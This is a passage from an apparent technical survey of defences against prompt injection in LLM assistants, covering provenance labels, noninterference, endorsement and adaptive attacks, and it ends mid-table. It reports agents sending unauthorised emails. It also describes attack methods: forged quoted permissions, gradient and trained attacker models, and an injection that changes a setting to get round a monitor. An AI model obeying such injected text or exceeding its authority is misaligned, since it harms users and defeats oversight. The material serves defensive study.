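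where $I$ is the identity matrix. Both are proportional to the attention weight. When training against injections began, the penalties already kept the assistant from reading much external text. If they cut the weight of an injected token to 0.001, the token could hardly affect the answer, and any correction that passed through it was a thousandth of what it would have been at full weight.

The model was therefore already answering correctly, so training gave it almost no pressure to learn what the ring vector for external text should mean. It also gave little pressure to learn the general resistance that the fine-tuned model without rings had acquired. When the penalties were removed, the model had to process injections at full strength for practically the first time. Mistral is an exception on these items. It obeyed 8.1% of the injections, so it must have learned some resistance that didn't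 depend on the penalties, but it obeyed 94.8% on the DataSentinel set.

A fair test of the vectors would keep the penalties at zero throughout training, so that the model had to rely on the vectors. Kariyappa and Suh's comparison comes close. Their models with segment vectors, which had no attention penalties, obeyed at most 1% of fixed attacks. The models with delimiters performed just as well, so the vectors may not have helped, but a model can evidently learn to resist ordinary injections without an attention penalty.

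### Labels for the model's own words

Everything so far concerns text that the application put into the prompt. When the model generates text, only the ID of each chosen token goes back into the input. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the ID takes about 17 bits, all of which are needed to identify the token, so it has no room for a label. The new token then starts again from the embedding table, like any other.

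So even a label that survived perfectly to the last layer can't attach itself to the next word. The software has to assign one, and the four designs that specify a rule all chose differently:

| Design | Label on the model's own tokens | When the model restates an invoice line |
|---|---|---|
| Attention gates, Shilov and colleagues | trusted, like the user's text | untrusted text becomes trusted |
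| Four rings, Zhang and colleagues | a class of their own | ring 3 text becomes ring 1 text |
| A vector at every layer, Kariyappa and Suh | the lowest of three levels, below data | the level drops |
| Hard mask, Gupta | the lowest trust score of anything earlier | the score stays low |

Suppose the assistant makes notes before it pays, and one of them is "Invoice says to pay account 5512", which is the stranger's account. Attention gates partly block access to the invoice while the model generates this note, but some heads must still be able to copy from it so that the assistant can find the amount. The software appends "5512" and labels it as trusted. A number that had appeared only in untrusted text now also appears in text with the same label as the user's request.

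The three-token example gives an idea of the consequences. It had scores of 1 for the user's request, 2 for the supplier's line and 3 for the injected line, and a penalty that divided the weight of everything in the invoice by ten. Add the note as a fourth token, with the same score as the injected line:

| | User's request | Supplier's line | Injected line | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the note | 50% | 14% | 37% | – |
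| Note labelled trusted | 11% | 3% | 8% | 79% |
| Note labelled untrusted | 36% | 10% | 27% | 27% |

If the note is labelled trusted, the position that chooses the payee takes 86% of its input from the two copies of the stranger's account number. The penalty on the invoice still works as designed, but it no longer matters much. Labelling the note untrusted would help, but the two penalised copies together would still outweigh the user's request.

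The rings start with the same problem, because the assistant initially has a large penalty for reading ring 3 but none for reading its own earlier text in ring 1. Training can add a penalty for ring 1, but it would apply to all of the assistant's text. A penalty large enough to suppress the note about account 5512 would also suppress a note such as "The user wants to pay the supplier".

Labelling the model's own text as untrusted would not easily fix this, because each generated token has two roles. The model first uses the token's position to read earlier text and produce the next token, and later positions then read the token as text. For the first role, the token needs a trusted label, because the attention gates that restrict reading from the invoice are the ones for trusted readers. If the label changed to untrusted, the position where the model chooses the payee would switch to the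 gates that the model learned for text inside documents. Training would not have prepared those gates to protect a decision.

A separate class for the model's own text is better in this respect. Zhang and colleagues' table has a row for the assistant as reader and a column for the assistant as source, so a designer could guard the assistant as a reader and also discount it as a source. They also point out that the number of rings isn't fixed, so a designer could put the assistant's text in one ring before it reads anything external and in another afterwards. But every note written after the invoice would be in the second ring, including those that only repeat what the user asked for.

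Kariyappa and Suh rank the model's response below even the data. But each level in their design is only a learned vector whose meaning depends on the training examples. Those examples are single exchanges with conflicts between the user's instructions and instructions in the data. Because the response comes last, none of them has a conflict between the user's instructions and an instruction in the model's own earlier reply. The vector for the lowest level may do little more than mark text as part of the answer. If the model did apply the ranking literally, an assistant working in several steps would give its own plan less priority than data such as an invoice.

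Gupta's rule applies Denning's join to each new token, so restating a line can't raise its trust either. The note about account 5512 gets the invoice's low score however the assistant phrases it. But the position where the model chooses the payee also gets that low score, so a mask that protects only trusted positions from untrusted text doesn't protect it.

When Gupta switched the rule off, attack success rose from 0% to 3.2%. This result is hard to interpret because the printed mask restricts reading in the wrong direction, and the description of the test doesn't specify which score the generated tokens had with the rule off.

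### Warnings, notes and the model's own voice

A trusted label on generated text also complicates warnings. A good assistant would tell the user that the invoice contains an instruction to pay a stranger, but the warning has to say what the instruction was. Under the attention gates, this puts the content of the injection into the trusted channel. The surrounding words may help, because "the invoice contains a suspicious instruction to" makes the source clear. But the model then has to infer the source from wording again, which the labels were meant to make unnecessary.

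The role probes suggest that wording is a poor safeguard in models that have only tags. When Ye and colleagues put the assistant's answers inside tool tags, the probes still identified the answers as the assistant's own, with probabilities between 85% and 98%. The effect was weaker for user messages. Suppose an assistant saves its note about account 5512 in a file and opens the file a week later. The application would label the contents as tool output, but in a model with ordinary role tags, the hidden states would probably still represent the note as something the assistant had said. Changing the tag on a model's own words may therefore do little unless the model has been trained to rely on tags over style.

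It is uncertain how often restated text does harm in practice. In Shilov and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the assistants worked in several steps and everything they wrote was labeled trusted, yet only about 1% of the fixed attacks succeeded. If restating an injection routinely defeated the gates, the rate should have been higher. The rate may have been low partly because the gated model seldom restates injections. In the email test, it flagged about 3% of the planted orders, compared with 11% for the model without gates, so orders rarely reached the trusted channel. An assistant trained to report injections would copy them there much more often.

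None of these groups reports an experiment that measures the effect directly. Such an experiment would resemble the swap in *ASIDE*, but with the assistant's own note in place of the planted instruction. The researchers would keep the whole conversation fixed, label the note about account 5512 first as trusted and then as untrusted, and count how often the payment goes to the stranger with each label.

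## Whether untrusted text can inform an answer without instructing it

Even if a label lasted through every layer and into the assistant's own notes, designers would still have to decide what it should prevent. They can't demand noninterference for the whole answer, because untrusted text sometimes should change it. If a supplier corrects an invoice from €40 to €4,000, a summary of the invoice should change too. Ordinary software has the same difficulty. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) gives the example of a password checker, whose output has to depend on the secret password for it to accept the right one.

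A weaker property would have to let the invoice affect the summary but stop it from redirecting the payment. Most of the plausible candidates either are hard to define or exclude nothing.

### "No instruction-level influence"

Zhang and colleagues write the goal of their Provenance-Aware Transformer as

$$I(f_i \to y) \not\models \text{instruction}(f_i) \quad \text{for every token } f_i \text{ in ring 3},$$

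where $I(f_i \to y)$ is the token's influence on the output $y$. The formula allows a token to influence the output as long as the output doesn't reflect an instruction that the token carries. But they define neither $I$ nor "instruction", and a single token such as "5512" is not an instruction anyway.

Grammar alone doesn't reliably separate instructions from data, though the simplest definition treats commands as instructions and statements as data. Genuine invoices contain commands such as "Please pay within 30 days", and the user wants the assistant to take the due date from them. A statement such as "Our account number is now 5512" could lead the assistant to send the money to a stranger.

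Another option is to count any text that changes the assistant's actions as an instruction. The amount due would then count as an instruction, so the assistant couldn't use the invoice at all.

A definition closer to the ordinary meaning of prompt injection is that an instruction is text that would decide something the user didn't leave to the document. To apply this definition, the model has to know what the user did leave to the document, and a label on the invoice doesn't record that. The separation score avoids the problem by using test requests that nobody would mistake for data, such as asking for the word for a group of crows. That works for measurement, but it doesn't tell designers what to forbid in general.

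*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a related property, judgment integrity, for tasks such as reviewing a paper or ranking products. The decision $J(q,d)$ on a query $q$ and untrusted data $d$ should depend only on the content of $d$ that is relevant to the task. If $r_q(d)$ stands for that relevant content, the requirement becomes

$$J(q,d) = J(q,d') \quad \text{whenever } r_q(d) = r_q(d').$$

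This is noninterference for the irrelevant part of the document, so it is exact once someone has specified $r_q$. For an invoice, $r_q$ could return the supplier, the amount, the due date and the account. For a paper under review, it is much less clear whether $r_q$ should return the authors' praise of their own method. Even with the invoice, some program has to find the four values in the text. If a language model does this, an injected line can make it return an account that isn't the supplier's.

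### The user picks the function

Programmers separate code from data by letting the user choose a function and treating the data as its argument. In an assistant, the user's request $u$ would likewise select a function $g(u)$, and the document $d$ would only be its input. The output would be $g(u)(d)$, and the document would not affect which function the assistant runs.

Every model already satisfies this condition. Take any model, however easily an attacker can manipulate it, and write its output as $y = f(u,d)$. Now define $g(u)$ as the function that takes a document $d$ and returns $f(u,d)$. Then

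$$g(u)(d) = f(u,d) \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } d,$$

and $g(u)$ depends only on the user's request. Mathematicians call this rewriting currying. It also works for models that choose tokens at random, with $f(u,d)$ as a probability distribution.

Suppose a vulnerable assistant pays whichever account is listed in the last line of an invoice, and a stranger adds a last line listing their own account. In this notation, the user's "pay it" selected the function "find the last line and pay the account in it". The stranger's line is only an argument to that function, but the assistant still pays the stranger.

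The idea excludes something only when the designer limits which functions $g(u)$ may be. The designer can limit the function's results, as when the reader in FIDES has to choose one of the user's eight suppliers. Allowing the function only to copy text from the document wouldn't help, because the document also contains the stranger's account number.

CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before reading the invoice. This is a practical version of $g(u)$ with a limit on the tool calls. But one step of the program uses a model to find the account number, and nothing limits which function of the invoice that model computes.

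### Protecting part of the output

Noninterference is easier to achieve for a chosen part of the output. Split the assistant's output into $c$, the sequence of tools it calls, and $v$, the contents of the arguments and of any text for the user. The requirement is then

$$c(u,d) = c(u,d') \quad \text{for all } u, d \text{ and } d'.$$

The condition only compares two lists of tool names, so nobody has to decide what counts as an instruction. Software can also enforce it by choosing the tools without access to the document. Either a separate model call, as in CaMeL, or a hard mask that satisfies the masking theorem can keep the document out of that choice.

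*Trident* (2026) proves a property of this kind for an assistant with three models. One plans, one reads untrusted text and one writes the security policy, while ordinary software checks everything they produce. In the strictest setting, no information from untrusted text reaches the planner. The assistant then proposes the same calls and gets the same replies whatever the attacker writes, provided the models' random choices and the user's decisions are held fixed. The comparison includes tool names and any argument the planner wrote itself, but not the contents of sealed variables, so two runs that pay different amounts can count as identical.

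The protected part, $c$, must cover how often the assistant calls each tool, since several payments can each stay below a limit but together exceed it. If the payee matters, the designer has to move it from $v$ to $c$, and then the assistant can't take it from the invoice. For a summary, $c$ is a single instruction to display some text, and $v$ is the whole summary. An attacker could still make the summary false, but couldn't make the assistant do anything except display it.

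For some requests, the assistant can't fix its list of tool calls in advance. In *Trident*'s main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email containing an invoice and some other requests, and the user asks the assistant to take care of them. The assistant can't know which tools it needs until some information from the email reaches the planner.

### Controlled exceptions

Security researchers have studied such exceptions mainly for secrets, and they call the deliberate release of a secret "declassification". Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity. Attackers can exploit either kind of exception. For example, a password checker reveals whether a guess matches the stored password, so an attacker who can store some other secret as the password can use the checker to test guesses at that secret.

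In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification as a condition on such releases. An attacker who interferes with the system should learn no more than one who only watches it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, state the condition for programs. Let $P_a(M)$ be what the attacker observes when the program runs on stored data $M$ with the attacker's code $a$ inserted. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the program is robust if

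$$P_a(M_1) = P_a(M_2) \;\Rightarrow\; P_{a'}(M_1) = P_{a'}(M_2)$$

for all stored data $M_1$ and $M_2$ that look alike to the attacker at the start and all attacks $a$ and $a'$. If one attack can't distinguish two sets of secrets, no other attack can either. The designer then only has to check that the releases are acceptable when nobody interferes.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, applies a similar comparison to assistants that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. The reference is an assistant with the same plan and checks, but whose model never follows instructions in the untrusted text. The real assistant is secure if it has no leak that the reference lacks. Because the plan is fixed, Dongol can define a successful injection as one that adds a call the plan doesn't contain or corrupts a value the plan uses, without analysing sentences.

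In one of Dongol's examples, the assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an attacker's email gets it to send the calendar, the assistant is still secure by this standard, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. If the email also gets it to send a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because the reference never sends the code to anyone. Under full noninterference, the assistant would be insecure in both cases.

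Dongol's criterion covers leaks but not unwanted actions such as payments. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the comparison to integrity. In one of its cases, a bill also contains an order to pay the attacker a fixed sum. The reference assistant follows its plan and never makes the extra payment. But if the plan is to pay the account printed on the bill, and the attacker prints their own account there, the reference assistant would pay the attacker too, so the comparison wouldn't reveal anything wrong.

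### What an endorsement commits the user to

Myers and colleagues define endorsement by requiring that a program that endorses a value still meet the robustness condition when that value is replaced with an arbitrary one. Their example is a shop that sells information and lets untrusted customers choose which item to buy. The customer's choice determines what the shop reveals, which violates robust declassification. But the shop is willing to sell any of the items, so it can safely endorse the choice.

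The same test is useful for the invoice. Before endorsing a value, the user should be willing to accept any value that could appear in its place. A choice among eight known suppliers might pass, but a free choice of account number fails because it could be the stranger's account.

The attacker also must not control whether the endorsement happens. If a program endorses an account number only when the invoice is marked "urgent", the attacker can trigger the endorsement by adding that word. Myers and colleagues' rules reject such a program. Garby and colleagues' LLMbda calculus allows the program to run the endorsement, but the result is still untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the program reached that step.

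### Counting the bits

A designer can also limit how much the untrusted text decides. If a value has $k$ possibilities, the text can choose among at most $k$ outcomes, which is $\log_2 k$ bits. For a text of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, this gives

$$200 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 200 \times 16.97 \approx 3{,}393 \text{ bits}.$$

| What the untrusted text decides | Possibilities | Bits |
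|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 |
| A choice among eight suppliers | 8 | 3 |
| An amount up to €5,000, to the cent | 500,000 | 18.9 |
| An eight-digit account number | 100 million | 26.6 |
| A text of 200 tokens | about $10^{1021}$ | 3,393 |

A designer can decide whether each of eight outcomes is tolerable, but can't review every possible 200-token text, each of which has room for more than 120 account numbers.

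Limiting the size of each answer isn't enough, because a planner could learn any eight-digit number from 27 yes-or-no questions. *Trident* therefore limits the total information across the whole task, with one budget, $\beta$, for answers that the planner sees and another, $\sigma$, for replies such as whether a call succeeded. If the user's decisions and the models' random choices are fixed, the attacker can choose among at most $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ sequences of calls and replies.

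For the caterer's email, the planner asks whether there is an invoice and which of three approved suppliers sent it. The answers carry $1 + \log_2 3 \approx 2.58$ bits. If the planner also learns whether one call succeeded, the total is 3.58 bits, which allows at most $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ sequences of answers. The invoice amount adds no bits because the planner never sees it, but the attacker can still choose it, so a separate rule has to cap it. *Trident* sets that cap at $5,000. The bit count therefore limits the attacker's influence on the plan, but not on everything the assistant sends or pays.

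For secrets, the average leak can be a more useful measure than the maximum. The yes-or-no answer to one guess at a random four-digit PIN could carry one bit. But the answer is "no" 9,999 times out of 10,000, so the attacker learns only about 0.0015 bits on average. Sabelfeld and Myers describe proposals to accept leaks below a threshold in cases like this. With an untrusted document, limiting the average offers little protection, because the attacker chooses the document and can pick the answer that does the most harm. *Trident* counts the same amount for every possible answer, which is safer.

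### An account number that only the invoice contains

The safest way to set the payee is to take the account number from a trusted source. In *Trident*'s example, the caterer's email can identify one of three approved suppliers, but the account number comes from the company's own records. A line in the email claiming the caterer's bank details have changed has no effect, and the system denies any payment to the new account without asking the user.

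It would do the same if the caterer really had changed banks, and someone would have to update the company's records before the assistant could pay. For a large company with regular suppliers, the protection is worth this extra step.

It doesn't work for the first invoice from a new plumber, because the account number appears nowhere else and the assistant needs all 26.6 bits of it from the untrusted document. A rule that allows every genuine account number also allows the stranger's, and the two numbers look equally plausible. Separating instructions from data doesn't help either, since an account number is the kind of data the user wanted from the invoice.

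This leaves endorsement by the user, who can approve one payment to one account. The label is useful because the software can show the user that the account number came from the invoice, but the label doesn't show whether the number is right. Checking the number only against the invoice doesn't help, because the attacker wrote it there.

### When the user wants the instructions followed

Sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow a document's instructions. If someone asks it to install a program, the installation guide contains the commands to run, and an assistant that treated the guide purely as information could describe the commands but not run them. In the earlier notation, the user has chosen the function "carry out the steps in this document", which a strict ban on instruction-level influence would forbid.

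*Trident* sorts requests by how much they leave for outside text to determine. "Tell Jane I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing. The caterer request leaves the actions open but specifies the event and the account to pay from. "Do what Jane's email says" leaves everything open, and *Trident* concedes that no policy can always distinguish the user's intention from an attacker's here.

The user can still limit what the instructions may affect. The assistant could run the installation in an isolated environment without access to payments, private files or other programs. Noninterference would then apply to everything outside the environment, but the guide would fully control what happens inside it. An attacker who altered the guide could ruin the installation or install a malicious program, which might do harm later if the user moves it out of the environment.

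The assistant's settings also have to be outside the environment. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes an injection in a source file that makes an assistant change a setting and then run a command that its monitor would otherwise deny. Withdrawing approval for the command doesn't prevent this, because the changed setting grants the approval again. The monitor has to block changes to the settings once the assistant reads anything untrusted. It also has to switch off automatic approval, in case the assistant has already turned it on.

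Any endorsement of the guide needs a clear boundary. A web page with installation steps may also have comments from strangers below them, and a user who trusts the program's developer hasn't agreed to obey those comments. Labeling the parts of the page separately would help, if the application can tell them apart.

### The argument that agents will always fall for injections

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data misses the main problem. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email need not contain a hidden command. Whether the assistant should act or refuse depends on whether the approval is real.

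Their argument builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. According to the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Each norm specifies a sender, a receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may flow.

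Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five elements to an assistant's actions. For a payment, the elements include who asked for it, who receives the money and what authority the user gave. An injection supplies a false value for one of these, such as a forged approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true. The theory explains why attacks with no suspicious wording can work, and why a fixed rule such as "never act on an approval in an email" blocks some legitimate requests.

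They then prove a trade-off. Take two situations in which the assistant has exactly the same information, including the results of any checks. In one, the payment is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has forged the claim that makes it look appropriate. Since the information is the same, the assistant must pay with the same probability $p$ in both, so

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the attacker}} + \underbrace{1-p}_{\text{refuses the genuine request}} = 1.$$

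At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. For example, an assistant that pays 30% of the time obeys 30% of such forgeries and refuses 70% of the matching genuine requests. A more capable model has the same limit, because its input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

The proof is correct, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown every application has one. They expect such pairs to become more common as assistants act with less supervision.

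### What the experiments add

To test current defences, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. One version falsely claims that someone has already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other only invites a reply. The user either asks for a summary, so the assistant shouldn't send anything, or authorises replies. These are the shares of cases in which each model sent an email:

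| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | With SecAlign's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Invites a reply | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claims authorisation | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies authorised | Invites a reply | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies authorised | Claims authorisation | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign's training made unauthorised replies much more common, which is good evidence that training a model to resist planted commands doesn't teach it the limits of its authority. But the false claim added only three or four percentage points. Most of the errors came from models replying too readily to ordinary emails, so the table provides little evidence about forged authority.

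Two injection detectors could hardly tell the two kinds of email apart, with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. They were given only the email, not the user's request, and no detector could have judged from the email's text alone whether its claim was true.

In a stronger test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and revised emails to attack an assistant based on the same model. The user had asked the assistant only for a summary. With three series of up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best attack emails also worked on three other models, in 63.3% to 92.6% of cases. The most common trick was to quote, below the new message, a forged earlier one in which the user gave the assistant permission to reply.

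This result supports provenance labels more than it undermines them. The application has a record that the quoted message arrived in someone else's email and was not typed by the user. Software that accepts permission only from the user's own messages would not send the reply, however convincing the quotation was. As the trade-off predicts, it would also not send the reply when the quotation was genuine, but the user could then give permission directly.

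Another experiment, with no attacker, used 100 email threads in which a colleague made one request that the assistant could carry out and one that would require an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Stating the limit therefore removes much of the ambiguity, and a rule in ordinary software could stop the remaining messages.

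### How verification changes the argument

The best reply to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, which they accept, is that an assistant can get more information before it acts. If a trusted source confirms whether the department head approved the refund, the two situations no longer look the same, and the theorem doesn't apply. The assistant can also ask the user. An assistant that is allowed to check first can avoid both errors, though it will take longer to act.

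They answer that attackers can invent endless claims and that each method of checking covers only some of them. This is a serious objection to an assistant that has to judge every claim by itself, but it matters less for one that can take only a few consequential actions. An attacker can invent any number of reasons for paying account 5512, but the assistant needs to verify only that the account belongs to the supplier and that the user owes the money.

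The argument also uses "prompt injection" more broadly than most of the work on provenance labels. A forged invoice that looks genuine could fool an experienced accountant, who wouldn't be following hidden instructions. A label can prevent the invoice from adding a payment to the plan, whether or not the assistant believes the invoice, but it can't correct a false account number. The user could check the account number by calling the plumber on a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

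## How the approaches fare against adaptive attackers and in working agents

A hard mask or an external check can rule out some kinds of influence for every possible text. The case for marking each token or using a finite attention penalty rests on how rarely attacks succeed in tests, because neither design can give that guarantee. The relevant test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker develops against the particular defence, because someone who wants an invoice paid to another account won't give up when the first injected line fails.

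### Low rates on fixed tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They used automated searches and human volunteers, with no tight limit on compute. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

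Three of the 12 defenses rely on delimiters. Spotlighting, which marks part of the prompt and tells the model how to treat it, let as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeed, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate against Meta's SecAlign model rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Against StruQ, the adaptive attack succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried.

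Nasr and colleagues did not test segment vectors, ASIDE, AIR, attention gates or CaMeL, so their results don't refute any of those designs. But the results do show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how a defense will fare against adaptive attackers. One possible reason is that StruQ and SecAlign learn from a fixed set of injections. Nasr and colleagues point out that this kind of training also failed for image classifiers, and that searching for new attacks during training and training on those worked better. AIR, the four rings and the attention gates also learned from fixed injections.

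Automated searches can also miss attacks that people find. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a shared selection of scenarios, while more than 500 volunteers collectively succeeded in all of them. The adaptive tests of AIR, the rings and the gates were all automated.

### Gradient attacks on labelled models

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how each change to the injected text would affect the output. Kariyappa and Suh gave such an attacker 100 tokens to optimise for each of 208 tasks. The attack ran for 50 steps on models with supervised fine-tuning and 200 steps on models with preference training, and took around 30 minutes per task on one GPU. The goal was to make the model print a fixed word. These are the success rates, which they calculated from the probability the model gave to that word:

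| Model and training | No defence | Delimiters | Segment vectors | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 77.5% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 99.5% | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference | 99.5% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 99.5% | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 99.5% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

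AIR did best in all six rows, which is good evidence for renewing the label at every layer. The benefit varies a lot. Kariyappa and Suh report a reduction of 1.6 to 9.2 times compared with the next best method, but in the last row the reduction is only 1.4 times, from 4.0% to 2.8%. They also describe steady improvement from delimiters to segment vectors to AIR, although on the smallest model segment vectors did worse than delimiters under both kinds of training.

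The training method mattered about as much as the type of label. With delimiters alone, preference training cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 77% to 13%, even though the attacker had four times as many steps.

All of these rates could be higher under a stronger attack. The attack was still improving as the number of steps grew, and Nasr and colleagues give 500 steps as the usual setting for this type of attack. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that AIR has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might succeed.

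Zhang and colleagues allowed 2,000 steps against their Provenance-Aware Transformer, but their attacker had to find one text that worked across many tasks, which is harder than optimising a new text for each. They ran two such attacks on Llama-3-8B:

| Model | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.71% | 48.44% |
| Fine-tuned, no rings | 3.19% | 19.69% |
| Fine-tuned, with rings | 1.44% | 1.56% |

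The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the second attack, 47.81% for the original model and 0.87% with rings. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly all the protection against the first attack, while the rings add a good deal against the second.

Optimising the text cannot change its ring, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the result. But text with a high enough attention score can still offset a finite penalty.

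The low rates may partly reflect a weak search. The derivatives that guide a gradient attack shrink as the attention weight on the attacker's text falls, just as they do in training. The search can then stall even if a successful text exists, and an attacker who finds that text another way can still use it.

### Attention gates against a trained attacker

Tests of attention gates provide some direct evidence of this. Shilov and colleagues trained a small language model to write injections, rewarding it when the target's first tool call was the one the injection was meant to trigger. This is a black-box attack, since it needs only the target's replies. They trained each attacker on 310 goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark for assistants with tools, and it produced about 99,000 trial injections during training. They then tested it on 100 new goals.

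They trained separate attackers against the undefended model, the SecAlign version and the gated version, and tried each one on all three. For GPT-OSS-20B, they also trained one against GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and tried it on the same targets. The table gives the rate for the most successful attacker in each case. "Effort" is a setting for how much GPT-OSS-20B reasons before acting.

| Target | Undefended | SecAlign | Gates |
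|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 100% | 82% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

At medium effort, all three versions of GPT-OSS-20B resisted all of the benchmark's fixed attacks. The fixed test therefore did not distinguish a model that an adaptive attacker could beat 97% of the time from one it could beat 10% of the time.

With the same training data, the gates did far better than SecAlign in every row. The attacker trained against the gates managed only 3%, less than the one trained against SecAlign, and was not the source of the 10%. Shilov and colleagues think this is because the attacker facing the gates rarely got a reward, so it had little to learn from. During training, it succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the attacker facing SecAlign.

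At low effort, the attacker succeeded more often in training (40%) and reached 36% on the new goals. On Llama-3.3-70B, it never succeeded in training, so the 1% for that model is the success rate of an attack borrowed from SecAlign. That rate is weak evidence of what an attacker with a better way to learn could do.

An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 36% of the time at medium effort and 40% at low effort. The gated GPT-OSS-20B was much more robust than Luna at medium effort and about equally robust at low effort.

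Attacks developed on one model can work on another, so keeping a model's weights private doesn't remove the risk. At medium effort, an attacker trained on the SecAlign version of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 91% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and never against Claude Haiku 4.5. Shilov and colleagues caution that a low success rate for an attack developed on another model doesn't prove that a model is robust.

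### Three times the compute

For a white-box test, Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, refine an existing attack over 50 rounds, specifically to beat the gates. They ran the result on 100 AgentDojo cases and 100 InjecAgent goals, with a budget of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per case. This is how much compute the attack needed to succeed in half the cases:

| Benchmark | Undefended and SecAlign | Gates |
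|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | $2.2$ to $2.3 \times 10^{16}$ | about $6 \times 10^{16}$ |
| InjecAgent | $0.85$ to $0.95 \times 10^{16}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{16}$ |

The gates roughly tripled the effort an attack required, while SecAlign hardly increased it by this measure. With the full budget on InjecAgent, the attack succeeded at least once in 95% of cases against the undefended model, 100% against SecAlign and 90% against the gates.

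A factor of three is a real improvement over the alternatives, but it's a small margin for a security boundary. In cryptography, adding two bits to a key makes an exhaustive search take four times as much computation. The attack here also needs little computation to begin with. A data-centre GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second would perform the required $6 \times 10^{16}$ in ten minutes. Nasr and colleagues propose that nobody should call a defence computationally secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day, and the gates fall well short of that standard.

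This attacker needs the weights, which are public for both models. If a company kept its gated model's weights private, attackers would be limited to black-box attacks, at least until someone found a white-box attack on a similar model that also worked on the company's model.

### What the defences cost in ordinary use

SecAlign's poor score on multiple-choice questions with worked examples was part of a wider pattern. On several standard benchmarks, with everything labelled as trusted, all the defended models that Shilov and colleagues tested scored about as well as the originals when the prompt had no examples. With examples, some did much worse:

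| Benchmark and model | Undefended | SecAlign | ASIDE | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 1 example, Llama-3.3-70B | 93.7% | 2.0% | – | 93.2% |
| General knowledge, 5 examples, Llama-3.3-70B | 82.8% | 28.4% | – | 82.4% |
| General knowledge, 5 examples, GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 54.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Harder questions, 5 examples, GPT-OSS-20B | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |

SecAlign had a similar problem in conversation. In 100 conversations with three unrelated requests each, the original Llama and the gated version completed nearly every request. SecAlign completed only 43% of the second requests when they came with untrusted data. It tended to continue with an earlier request or treat the new one as data for that earlier request. When the untrusted data came with the first request instead, SecAlign completed 71% of the second requests and 82% of the third, although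 these had no untrusted data of their own.

All three defences learned from similar single-turn examples, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training data might fix SecAlign's failures.

ASIDE fared worst in agents. Every version trained on GPT-OSS-20B lost the ability to call tools properly. Of the several adaptations tried for this model, the one that did best on ASIDE's original benchmarks completed only 10% of AgentDojo's tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks.

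At least part of this must come from fine-tuning the whole model on narrow data rather than from the rotation. When every token is trusted, ASIDE rotates nothing, yet its score on the harder questions still fell from 68.3% to 52.1%. ASIDE's own experiments used smaller base models and single exchanges, and a version trained on tool use might do much better.

### Results in working agents

On Llama-3.3-70B, Shilov and colleagues compared the gates with Meta's released SecAlign model on four agent benchmarks. WASP is for agents that use websites, and LLMail-Inject is for an assistant that summarises emails. The attacks in all four are fixed, and the completion rates are for runs without an attack:

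| Benchmark | Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
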